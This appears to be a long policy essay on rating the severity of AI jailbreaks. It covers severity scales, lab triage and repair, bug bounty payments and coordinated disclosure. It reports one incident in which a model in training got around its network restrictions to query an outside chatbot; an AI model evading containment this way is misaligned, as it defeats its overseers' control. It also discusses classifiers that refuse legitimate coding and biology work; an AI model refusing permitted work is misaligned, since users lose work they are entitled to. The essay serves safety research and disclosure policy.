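Adding up four scores gives some protection against rater error, since independent errors partly cancel. But errors in jailbreak ratings probably aren't independent, because a reviewer who finds a jailbreak alarming is likely to score it too high on every axis.

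The Forum could find out how serious the problem is fairly easily, by having reviewers from all its members separately score the same set of old jailbreak reports. A high rate of agreement would mean little unless the set included plenty of serious jailbreaks, because reviewers who give most reports the same score will often agree by chance. If two reviewers each rated 80% of reports CJS-0 and picked those reports at random, they would still agree on CJS-0 for 64% of all reports (0.8 × 0.8).

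### A scale that counts instead

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* leaves much less to the reviewer. Multiplied out, its formula is:

JEF score = 2.5V + 1.5M + 3S + 3Q

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. S is the share of tested subjects on which it works, or 0 if the technique can't transfer between subjects. Q is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1.

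In 0DIN's published example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its output averages 80% for quality. These contribute 1.5, 1.05, 2 and 2.4 points respectively, for a score of 6.95 out of 10.

Two people who ran the same tests on the same models should get nearly the same JEF score, because scoring is mostly counting. Even the quality score relies on standardized tests, such as checking an answer for particular technical details. The choice of models can still change the result. If the jailbreak in the example were tried on models from five more vendors and failed on all of them, V would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, lowering the score by 0.75 points before counting any change in M. 0DIN limits this effect by capping the count at 5 vendors and 31 models.

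The drawback is that JEF doesn't measure what an attacker gains. One of its five standard tests checks whether the model will reproduce text from the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book, which an attacker could get from a library. The others concern illegal drugs, a nerve agent and anthrax, and none covers hacking. JEF does have one crude baseline, which is that a technique must work on at least one model outside a short list of models, including xAI's Grok, that 0DIN considers already too willing to break content rules.

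A jailbreak can therefore rank near the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other. Suppose a jailbreak works on every vendor, model and subject that 0DIN tests, with 90% output quality. Its JEF score is 9.7. If the only hacking help it unlocks is already in beginners' tutorials, its capability gain is 0 and its rating under the July draft is CJS-0.

Suppose 0DIN adds a hacking test, which it may do because it plans to expand the set. A different jailbreak works on only one of the 31 models, unlocks only hacking, and produces perfect output. V is 0.2, M is about 0.03, S is 0 and Q is 1, for a JEF score of about 3.5. Under the July draft, the same jailbreak could get the maximum score for capability gain. It could also score high on breadth, because the draft counts different hacking tasks, whereas JEF counts different subjects. If the technique were public and worked on the first try,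 it would be a strong candidate for CJS-4.

The July draft's rating seems more sensible in both cases, at least for a lab worried about cyberattacks. But JEF also measures whether the same technique works on other companies' models, which the draft's four axes leave out. JEF is probably more reliable but less valid than the July draft. A lab could reasonably use both, starting with a quick JEF measurement and then having a reviewer apply the draft.

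### When a lab scores its own product

The disagreements so far have all been honest, but a lab that rates a jailbreak of its own model also has reasons to want a low score. A high score could alarm customers, force engineers to drop other work, and invite the kind of government intervention that took Fable 5 offline. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's own severity scale.

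There is some evidence that labs already argue severity down. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that labs listen to reports but "contest severity", decide for themselves when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has unusually good access, as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. But this is one side's account. People who report jailbreaks have their own reasons to want high ratings, since a severe finding brings more attention and sometimes more money, and a lab that contests a rating may be right.

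The July draft's rule against lowering a computed level doesn't constrain the scores used to compute it. Suppose Reviewer B in the table is right and the jailbreak deserves a 9. A lab that prefers a lower rating can score it as Reviewer A did, one point lower on both capability gain and discoverability, and can defend each choice. The total is then 7, the floor is CJS-2, and the lab has complied with the rule. A reviewer can raise the level but doesn't have to, and that reviewer may work for the same lab.

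An honest reviewer who resolves every close call in the employer's favour will still produce low ratings. The best protection is probably to have someone outside the lab score the jailbreak before seeing the lab's numbers, and to publish all four scores. Outsiders could then dispute a particular score without questioning the lab's good faith.

### Who settles a disagreement

In the July draft, Anthropic does not name anyone to settle disagreements over scores. It allows a higher level where "it is judged" that the scoring understates the risk, but does not specify who judges. Anthropic reviews the potential jailbreaks that researchers submit for Fable 5. It is unclear whether the Forum has appointed an arbiter for the November framework.

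Resilient Cyber would prefer the framework to move to an independent industry body, and considers the security non-profit OWASP the most natural home. The recommendation is not neutral, because OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities and the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Such a body could make the wording of the scale more credible, but it would also need access to the technique and the model to settle a dispute over a particular jailbreak.

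A government tester might get that access more easily. After the Amazon report, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified that Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber. That tested the fix, but to check a severity rating, the center would also have to run the jailbroken model and its weaker competitors on the same tasks and judge how much each one helped.

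## How could a rating change triage and repair inside a lab?

A severity rating could help a lab decide which jailbreak to work on first, whom to wake up, and how much disruption to accept while engineers look for a fix. It doesn't show whether a fix exists or how many legitimate requests the fix would block. Anthropic's explanation of the levels in the July draft attaches no deadlines or required actions to them, and it is unclear whether the Forum added any in November. Unless it did, a level changes a lab's work only if the lab sets its own rules for what each level requires.

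### From the report to a temporary block

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, lists many ways the company can learn of a safety problem, including automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, external reporting forms, regulators and the press. A rating can't help when a report first arrives because nobody has scored the report yet. A lab could ask reporters to suggest their own scores on the four axes and use those to decide what to read first, though many reporters would inflate their scores.

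The next step is to reproduce the jailbreak, which usually takes more tries than reproducing a software flaw. Suppose a technique works on one try in ten. An engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing nothing and may wrongly dismiss the report. After thirty tries, that chance falls to about 4%. A high suggested score could justify the extra tries, and the results would also help the lab score ease of weaponization.

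Scoring can be slow because the reviewer has to give the same tasks to weaker models and other tools. Anthropic has said that for the most severe class of jailbreaks it will start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". That promise applies only after scoring ends, so a lab that takes a week to confirm a CJS-4 could keep the promise and still leave the jailbreak open for a week. It would be safer to block anything that could plausibly be a CJS-4 and finish scoring afterwards. If the score turns out low, the lab can remove the block, and users will have had a few days of unnecessary refusals.

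A level can also determine how senior the people handling the report should be. It is little help in choosing their team, because that depends on how the jailbreak works. Two CJS-3 jailbreaks may need different engineers if one fools a classifier and the other exploits a gap in the model's refusal training. The separate axis scores are more useful for choosing a team. If discoverability is high, for example, investigators should search usage records for other people who already have the technique.

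To block a jailbreak temporarily, the lab might make a classifier stricter, suspend accounts, send some requests to a weaker model, or take the whole model offline. The severity level could set the most disruptive step that the engineer on duty may take without asking anyone, which could save hours. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an OpenAI incident on 20 September in which a model in training got around its network restrictions and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The jailbreak ratings don't cover containment failures like this one, but a lab could lose time in the same way after a jailbreak report.

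### Repairing the Fable 5 jailbreak

The fix for the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June shows how much a repair can involve. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

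The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber attributes the 99% figure to the center, but Anthropic doesn't.

If a fix blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, but would also trigger about 99 blocks, which should give the lab's monitoring plenty to detect. The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, so retesting should include variations on it, preferably by people who didn't build the fix. The lab could use the severity level to decide how much retesting to do. For a CJS-1, rerunning the original prompts may be enough, while a CJS-4 might justify giving outside testers a week to try to get around the fix.

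The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 was already strict, because Anthropic had launched it with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Tech Jack Solutions cites early Anthropic figures that put fallbacks to the older model at fewer than 5% of sessions on average, before the new classifier. In announcing the repair, Anthropic did not say how much the rate had increased. If the fallback rate went from 4% to 5% on a service with a million sessions a day, the repair would interrupt another 10,000 sessions daily, probably mostly for programmers and security staff. During research for Resilient Cyber's article on jailbreak scoring, Fable 5's classifier flagged a search for recent literature on jailbreaks, and the session fell back to Opus 4.8.

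Anthropic did all this to fix a jailbreak that, on its own evidence, would be a CJS-0. The jailbreak's danger doesn't explain the repair, but Anthropic still had good reason to make it, since both of its newest models were offline under a government order and a somewhat overcautious Fable 5 was better than none. If a lab recorded the severity level separately from its other reasons for a fix, it could more easily revisit the fix once those reasons no longer applied.

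Even when a jailbreak is clearly dangerous, a lab also has to consider how many harmless requests a fix would block, which the severity level doesn't measure. Suppose a lab has two CJS-3 jailbreaks. Fixing one would block an extra 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, but the only available fix for the other would block 1 in 50. The lab should fix the first straight away. For the second, it might use the broad block briefly, look for a narrower one, or restrict the capability to vetted users. OpenAI already restricts access this way through its Daybreak programme, which gives approved cyber defenders access to stronger capabilities.

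### From a broad block to a lasting fix

A temporary block can last a long time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed a different set of classifiers. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it couldn't yet separate dangerous ones from ordinary ones precisely enough. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to allow and block. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

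The update came out on 7 August, two months after launch, and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. None of this was a response to a jailbreak, but a lab that blocks a jailbreak broadly would have to do similar work to narrow the block. Engineers handling new reports have little reason to revisit an old block that works, so it would make sense to give every temporary block a review date. The date should depend mostly on how many legitimate users the block affects, which the severity level doesn't measure.

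Some jailbreaks have no good fix for months. The July draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's level for this reason. The higher level makes sense as a warning to managers or governments, but it is less helpful in a repair queue, where it moves jobs that engineers can't finish ahead of ones they can. A lab could avoid this by recording in a separate field whether a fix exists.

Closing a report is also less final than for most software flaws. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. A lab can therefore close a report only for a particular technique and the variations it has tested. Old jailbreaks may also start working again when the lab makes a classifier less strict. The lab should keep the prompts from closed reports and rerun them after each update,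 starting with those rated at the highest levels. It can also close a report without a repair if free tools catch up and the capability gain falls to 0.

### What the four labs have published

OpenAI has published the fullest outline of its process. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which has procedures for deciding whether something is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain the problem, investigate its cause, scope and impact, and work on a longer-term solution. They may hold a retrospective afterwards. The public description of the plan includes no severity classes or response times.

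OpenAI publishes three risk tiers for the hacking ability of whole models, but they would be a poor guide for scoring capability gain at the low end of the scale. The lowest tier includes both help equivalent to public resources and "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. Under the July draft, equivalent help scores 0, while material assistance might well score higher.

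OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI investigates any failure of its safeguards, even if it caused no harm. Taken literally, this would include CJS-0 jailbreaks, so a rating could affect how thoroughly OpenAI investigates but not whether it does. For public products, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across multiple accounts, which could show whether anyone besides the reporter has used a jailbreak. The precise response times it gives are for other kinds of incident, such as stopping a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered a new internal process for reporting safety issues, which could bring in more reports from staff.

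Anthropic has made the clearest link between a jailbreak's severity and how quickly it responds. In June, it promised immediate mitigations for the worst jailbreaks and said it would use the proposed ratings to calibrate its responses. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. It gave no response times for less severe jailbreaks.

Microsoft's Security Response Center has its own severity classification for AI flaws. It has graded prompt injection, in which planted instructions redirect a model, largely by what the attacker can do to other users, such as stealing their data. A jailbreak that helps a user hack a stranger doesn't fit that criterion well, because the victim may have nothing to do with Microsoft's product. The same report could get a low grade from Microsoft and a high CJS level, and Microsoft would need a rule for which rating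 determines how quickly to fix the flaw. Microsoft also offers other companies' models, including Claude, through its Foundry service. It could restrict a customer's access there, but would depend on Anthropic to retrain Claude's classifiers.

Google DeepMind's published risk framework applies to whole models and gives outsiders little idea of how quickly the company would act on a particular jailbreak. Gleave describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. If so, researchers who jailbreak Google's or Microsoft's models may have trouble even submitting a report.

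It is unclear whether any of the four uses the November framework. Anthropic's statement in June was about its own proposal. Google and Microsoft helped draft that proposal, but this doesn't commit them to using the Forum's version. OpenAI belongs to the Forum, though Anthropic didn't name it as a drafting partner in June.

### Turning a level into an action

Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. But none of the July draft's four axes measures whether anyone is using a jailbreak. A secret, laborious technique that a criminal group is using to attack a hospital could therefore get a lower total than a widely shared one that nobody has yet used to do harm. A lab that went by the severity level alone could respond to the widely shared one first.

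SSVC, the decision tree behind US federal repair mandates, produces an action instead of a number. In CISA's 2022 guide, the action depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how far essential services and public well-being rely on the affected system. The mildest outcome, Track, means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, and a variant adds closer monitoring. Attend means repairing it sooner and involving supervisors. Act means repairing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

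"Stakeholder-specific" means that different organisations can use different trees. For example, a company that lets an AI agent change its production systems should ask what the agent can reach. A lab could use a tree like the rough sketch below.

| Is anyone using the jailbreak to cause harm? | CJS level | Can the lab block it without refusing many legitimate requests? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
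| Yes | 3 or 4 | Yes or no | Block it immediately and narrow the block later |
| Yes | 1 or 2 | Yes | Block it within days |
| Yes | 1 or 2 | No | Suspend the accounts involved and develop a narrower fix |
| No evidence | 3 or 4 | Yes | Block it within a day |
| No evidence | 3 or 4 | No | Senior staff choose between a broad block and vetted access |
| No evidence | 1 or 2 | Yes | Include a fix in the next classifier update |
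| No evidence | 1 or 2 | No | Record it and watch for use |
| Yes or no evidence | 0 | Yes or no | Leave the safeguards alone, but suspend anyone using it for crime |

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would be in the bottom row. If the government had seen a small capability gain and rated the jailbreak CJS-2, the lab would fix it in the next update or watch for its use, provided there was no evidence of harm. Neither action requires taking a model offline. Disagreements between CJS-1 and CJS-2 matter less under the tree because both ratings lead to the same action, but a disagreement between CJS-2 and CJS-3 would still matter a great deal.

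The first column is harder to fill in than it looks, because "no evidence" may mean that nobody has searched. Resilient Cyber notes that SSVC already relies on incomplete data about software flaws. A lab should search its usage records for the technique before filling in the column, and update the entry whenever its monitoring improves.

Published deadlines for each action would address Gleave's complaint that labs set their own timetables for updating safeguards. But an engineer with a day to stop a jailbreak will probably make the classifier stricter, since that is quick, even if it then refuses legitimate users. A manager who expects to miss the deadline also has a reason to argue for a lower severity score. Setting two deadlines would make the pressure for blunt fixes easier to manage, with a short one for stopping the jailbreak and a longer one for letting the blocked harmless requests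 through again.

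## What could the ratings change in bug bounties?

A lab could also use severity levels to decide how much to pay people who find jailbreaks in its models. OpenAI and Anthropic already run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, but their standing offers for jailbreaks cover only universal ones that obtain help with biological threats. Anthropic wrote the July draft for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, but as of August 2026 it paid nothing for those. The ratings may therefore have more effect on whether labs start paying for cyber jailbreaks than on the amounts they pay today.

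### Why most bounties exclude jailbreaks

In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people broadly accepted that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. OpenAI wrote in its policy at the time, posted on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". According to Gleave, Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave disputes this reasoning, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

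The exclusions remain common. In May 2026, the policy for Anthropic's main bug bounty still put jailbreaks out of scope and listed an email address for reporting them. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that also excludes jailbreaks, though it may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique that Amazon reported, which partly answers the reasonable worry about fixability. A severity rating would help with the separate risk that a lab could spend its whole budget on trivial findings. OpenAI already has a crude filter for these, since it won't reward a jailbreak that only makes a model rude or returns information that is easy to find with a search engine. Both kinds would presumably have a capability gain of 0 under the July draft.

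### The current programmes

OpenAI, which pays the most, turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July 2026 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt, entered in a fresh chat, to get the model to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation.

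Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers, and a set of harmful questions to try. Anthropic uses an unpublished rubric to set the payment based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. People outside the programme can report universal biological jailbreaks through a form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

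Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The programme launched on the bounty platform HackerOne after the Fable 5 dispute. In August, Gleave described it as unpaid, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced payments since.

| Programme | Jailbreaks that qualify | Who can take part | NDA | Payment | Who judges |
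|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000, or less for partial success | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | None, with case-by-case exceptions | Researchers who apply | Not stated | No set price for jailbreaks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | New and universal, biological | Accepted applicants | Yes | Up to $35,000 | Anthropic |
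| Anthropic cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | None as of August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Google | None, according to Gleave | – | – | None | – |

Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws would be awkward to use for setting jailbreak bounties because it is based largely on harm to other users of the product. Gleave doesn't discuss Microsoft's bounty terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked on a common rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company is working with industry partners to define one, but doesn't connect it to bounties. Anthropic's July draft doesn't attach payments to its levels either.

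### What bounties have found

The best public evidence comes from a challenge in which Anthropic invited people to get past its defences on eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

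The testing cost only about 18 cents per interaction and found the kind of jailbreak that Anthropic worries about most. HackerOne benefits when bounties look effective, but the counts are specific. They don't measure how dangerous the winning jailbreaks were, because passing a level doesn't show what an attacker would gain over existing tools.

OpenAI has disclosed less. When it doubled its reward in July, it didn't say whether anyone had won the previous one. Anthropic's maximum reward has also risen, from $15,000 in its 2024 programme to $25,000 in the one announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and then to $35,000. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or the labs may have more money and more to lose.

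Some of the most consequential jailbreaks of 2026 came from outside bug bounties. Amazon researchers found the one that led to the Fable 5 shutdown, and the UK AI Security Institute found the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Bounties also put off some potential participants. Gleave reports that Hacker News users reacted badly to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, partly because of the NDA and partly because entrants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work.

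The labs that pay for jailbreaks also have stronger safeguards, though this doesn't show that bounties are the reason. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's July tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, while testers jailbroke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Strong safeguards could easily be what makes the bounties possible, since a lab can afford a generous bounty only if valid reports are rare. Gleave says that tests on four frontier models found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of them. At $50,000 each, a hundred would cost $5 million.

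### Pricing a jailbreak by its level

A lab could pay by severity by multiplying the reward by the same factor at each successive level, since Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential. The table below uses a factor of five and a top payment equal to OpenAI's current reward. The payments are invented, and the point bands are the same illustrative ones as before.

| Level | Total score | Payment |
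|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Scoring stops at a capability gain of 0 | $0 |
| CJS-1 | 1–4 | $400 |
| CJS-2 | 5–8 | $2,000 |
| CJS-3 | 9–12 | $10,000 |
| CJS-4 | 13 or more | $50,000 |

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak that gets a model to write working exploits for newly announced flaws in web servers. It saves an expert several days per flaw, so its capability gain is 3. It works on several kinds of server but only for this one task, so its breadth is 2. It usually succeeds by the third try, so its ease of weaponization is 3. A good red team would probably find it within weeks, so its discoverability is 1. The total is 9, which makes it a CJS-3 with a bounty of $10,000.

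If the lab's reviewer gives it a 2 for capability gain instead, the total falls to 8 and the researcher gets $2,000. An $8,000 difference then depends on a single point, awarded by someone who works for the company that pays. The lab could soften the jumps by paying for points instead of levels:

payment = $400 × 5^((total − 1) / 4)

At the bottom of each band, this formula pays the same as the table, and each extra point raises the payment by about 50%. A total of 8 now earns roughly $6,700, so the disputed point costs the researcher about $3,300. The lab would pay more overall, because most findings would earn more than the minimum for their band. It would probably want to cap the reward at $50,000. The formula doesn't remove the other cliff, at a capability gain of 0, where the researcher still gets nothing.

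Even with the cliffs, a public scale would be better for researchers. Anthropic currently judges biological jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", so a disappointed participant has little basis for challenging a decision. With a published scale, the participant could dispute a particular score. Gleave proposes that an independent expert hear such appeals. Under his proposal, senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the lab would publish how often they do.

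### Paying for breadth

The labs already pay extra for breadth. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten of its questions and $10,000 for a set of prompts that together worked on all ten. Anthropic's challenge offered $20,000 and $10,000 for the equivalent results. In the invented table, four extra points for breadth always raise a jailbreak by one level and multiply the payment by five, unless the jailbreak is already at the top level.

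Paying more for universal jailbreaks makes sense because they are more dangerous, but it gives a researcher who has found a narrow one a reason to delay reporting it while trying to broaden it, which leaves the flaw unfixed in the meantime. Anthropic's security bounty pays only the first person to report a flaw, which makes waiting risky. A lab could further reduce the temptation to wait by paying for the narrow jailbreak at once and paying more if the same researcher broadened it within, say, two months.

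Researchers might also try to split one broad jailbreak into many narrow reports. The payments in the invented table would discourage this, because it would take more than five CJS-3 payments to exceed one CJS-4 payment. Anthropic's security bounty already has a suitable rule, under which several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one reward.

Severity pricing would still reward narrow jailbreaks better than the biology bounties do. A jailbreak that gave experts a great deal of help with a single vulnerability might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 3 for ease and 0 for discoverability. Its total of 7 would earn $2,000, or more if the reviewer used the discretion allowed by the draft to raise the level.

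### Paying least for the hardest work

Discoverability is the worst axis to base payments on. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores 0 on it, which is sensible for judging danger but would mean paying the least for the findings that took the most work.

Suppose two people report equally powerful jailbreaks, each scoring a total of 10 on the three axes other than discoverability. One is a specialist who spent four months developing a new technique, and the other copied a prompt from a forum. If the specialist's jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability and the copied one scores the full 4, their totals are 10 and 14, so the specialist gets $10,000 and the copier gets $50,000. Four months is roughly 670 working hours, so the specialist earns about $15 an hour for work that few people can do.

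The axis also penalizes discretion, because a technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A reporter could raise the reward fivefold by leaking the technique anonymously before the lab finished scoring it. The lab could refuse to pay for leaked techniques, but it would struggle to tell a leak from an independent discovery, so it might punish an honest researcher.

The simplest remedy is for the lab to use discoverability to decide how fast to respond, but not how much to pay. It would then need new bands for the remaining three axes. The lab would still want reports of public jailbreaks, and Anthropic says one aim of its biology bounty is to bring such reports into a single legitimate channel. A small flat fee should be enough for these reports, since noticing a forum post takes far less work than inventing a technique.

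### When the price falls during review

A moving baseline makes sense for triage, but if rewards depend on it, a researcher can lose money because the lab was slow to score the report. Suppose someone reports a CJS-4 jailbreak on 1 March, another company releases a free tool with the same abilities on 20 March, and the lab starts scoring on 1 April. The capability gain would then be 0 and the lab would pay nothing, so labs could save money by delaying their scoring.

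The lab could solve this by rating a jailbreak as of its submission date for payment and as of the current date for triage. It would have to keep a record of what other tools could do on each date, but it needs that record anyway to explain its ratings. Researchers would still have a reason to report quickly, because the value of an unreported jailbreak would keep falling. OpenAI's biology bounty already creates similar time pressure with a hard deadline. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 was in scope after that.

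Researchers would also need to prove the capability gain, and the most convincing proof is a dangerous output, such as an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Paying more for higher gain would encourage researchers to produce more of these outputs. Anthropic, by contrast, asks researchers in its security bounty not to exploit a flaw beyond what is needed to show that it exists. The biology bounties limit the problem by using fixed questions. A lab could do the same for hacking by giving participants a set of test systems with planted flaws, along with weaker models' results on those systems. Researchers wouldn't need to attack real software, and they and the lab would know the baseline before the work began.

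### How 0DIN prices jailbreaks

0DIN, which buys jailbreaks of many companies' models, already has a Social Impact Score for payments that is separate from its JEF score. The Social Impact Score runs from minor policy violations to life-threatening content. According to 0DIN's *Research*, rewards depend on the potential for real-world harm, not on technical novelty.

0DIN therefore doesn't aim to reward difficulty either, but by basing rewards on harm it at least avoids paying extra for a technique because it is public. The larger difference is that the July draft measures harm against what is already available. It would rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if the jailbreak produced lethal instructions found in every library, whereas 0DIN could score the same instructions high for social impact. Under 0DIN's approach, researchers wouldn't lose a reward because a competitor released a new tool, but 0DIN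 could also pay well for information that attackers already have.

A buyer that covers many companies also has reason to value a technique that works on all of their models. The July draft gives no extra points for this, so a researcher paid under it would have to claim a separate bounty from each lab, if the labs' confidentiality terms allowed it.

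## How could the ratings affect coordinated disclosure?

A shared rating could help researchers and labs agree on how long to keep a jailbreak secret. In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and waits until an agreed time to publish it. Software companies have worked this way for decades, but few AI labs offer this arrangement for jailbreaks, which are harder to handle this way than software flaws.

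### How coordinated disclosure works for software

A researcher who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and agrees with the researcher on a deadline for a fix, typically a few months away. The company then writes and releases the fix. After that, the researcher and the company publish an account of the flaw so that customers know to install the update. If the company misses the deadline, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

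When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, receiving reports, arranging fixes among the affected companies and then publishing advisories. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS Research, and Gleave cite it as a model for AI in their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure. They point out that no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under this system.

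### Where jailbreaks differ

A software company can usually tell when it has fixed a flaw, but a lab that fixes a jailbreak can be sure the fix works only on the variations it has tested. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), one of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreak reports is that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". If the details of a jailbreak have to stay secret until the fix is complete, they may never be published.

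The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but nobody knows which ones until someone tries it on each of them. By contrast, when a flaw turns up in a shared software library, each company can check whether it uses that library.

An attacker who reads a working jailbreak prompt only has to paste it, while one who reads about a software flaw usually still has to write an exploit and find a machine whose owner hasn't installed the update. Publishing a jailbreak also does less good than publishing a software flaw, because the lab changes a hosted model's safeguards for everyone at once and customers have nothing to install. Publication can still warn other labs, show the public how well a lab responds and give the researcher credit, but most of this is possible without including the prompt.

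Many AI companies have no disclosure process to adapt. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Only 11 vendors mentioned jailbreaks, and 3 of those treated them as eligible. The survey ended in 2025, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks.

### The researchers' complaint

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report a jailbreak. They tried the reporting tools in Google's products and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither lets a researcher explain how a jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act on what it receives through them. The NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties are another obstacle. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent.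 It is unclear whether a participant may warn another lab whose model has the same weakness. Labs also grade the reports themselves and set their own repair schedules.

Barton-Cooper's experience is one of the few documented cases. In September 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak that worked on three of four frontier models, and began reporting it that month to labs that had a reporting channel. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI), using the address listed in the company's bounty terms for problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

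Later Grok models resisted Barton-Cooper's jailbreak much better. The company may have acted on the report, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. An unannounced fix protects the public as well as an announced one, but the researcher can't tell when it is safe to publish.

The complaint is more convincing for biological and chemical jailbreaks than for cyber ones. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 lets researchers publish their findings after coordinating the timing with the company, and lets them report the same jailbreak to other affected labs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise it and attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government took Fable 5 offline. That is plausible, though Anthropic may also believe that a leaked biological jailbreak would do more lasting harm than a cyber one.

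### Proposals for a better route

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Researchers would still have to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential. They could describe their work in general terms once the lab had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. Before then, they could tell governments and other affected labs about the jailbreak. Labs would also publish their severity rubrics and accept reports all year.

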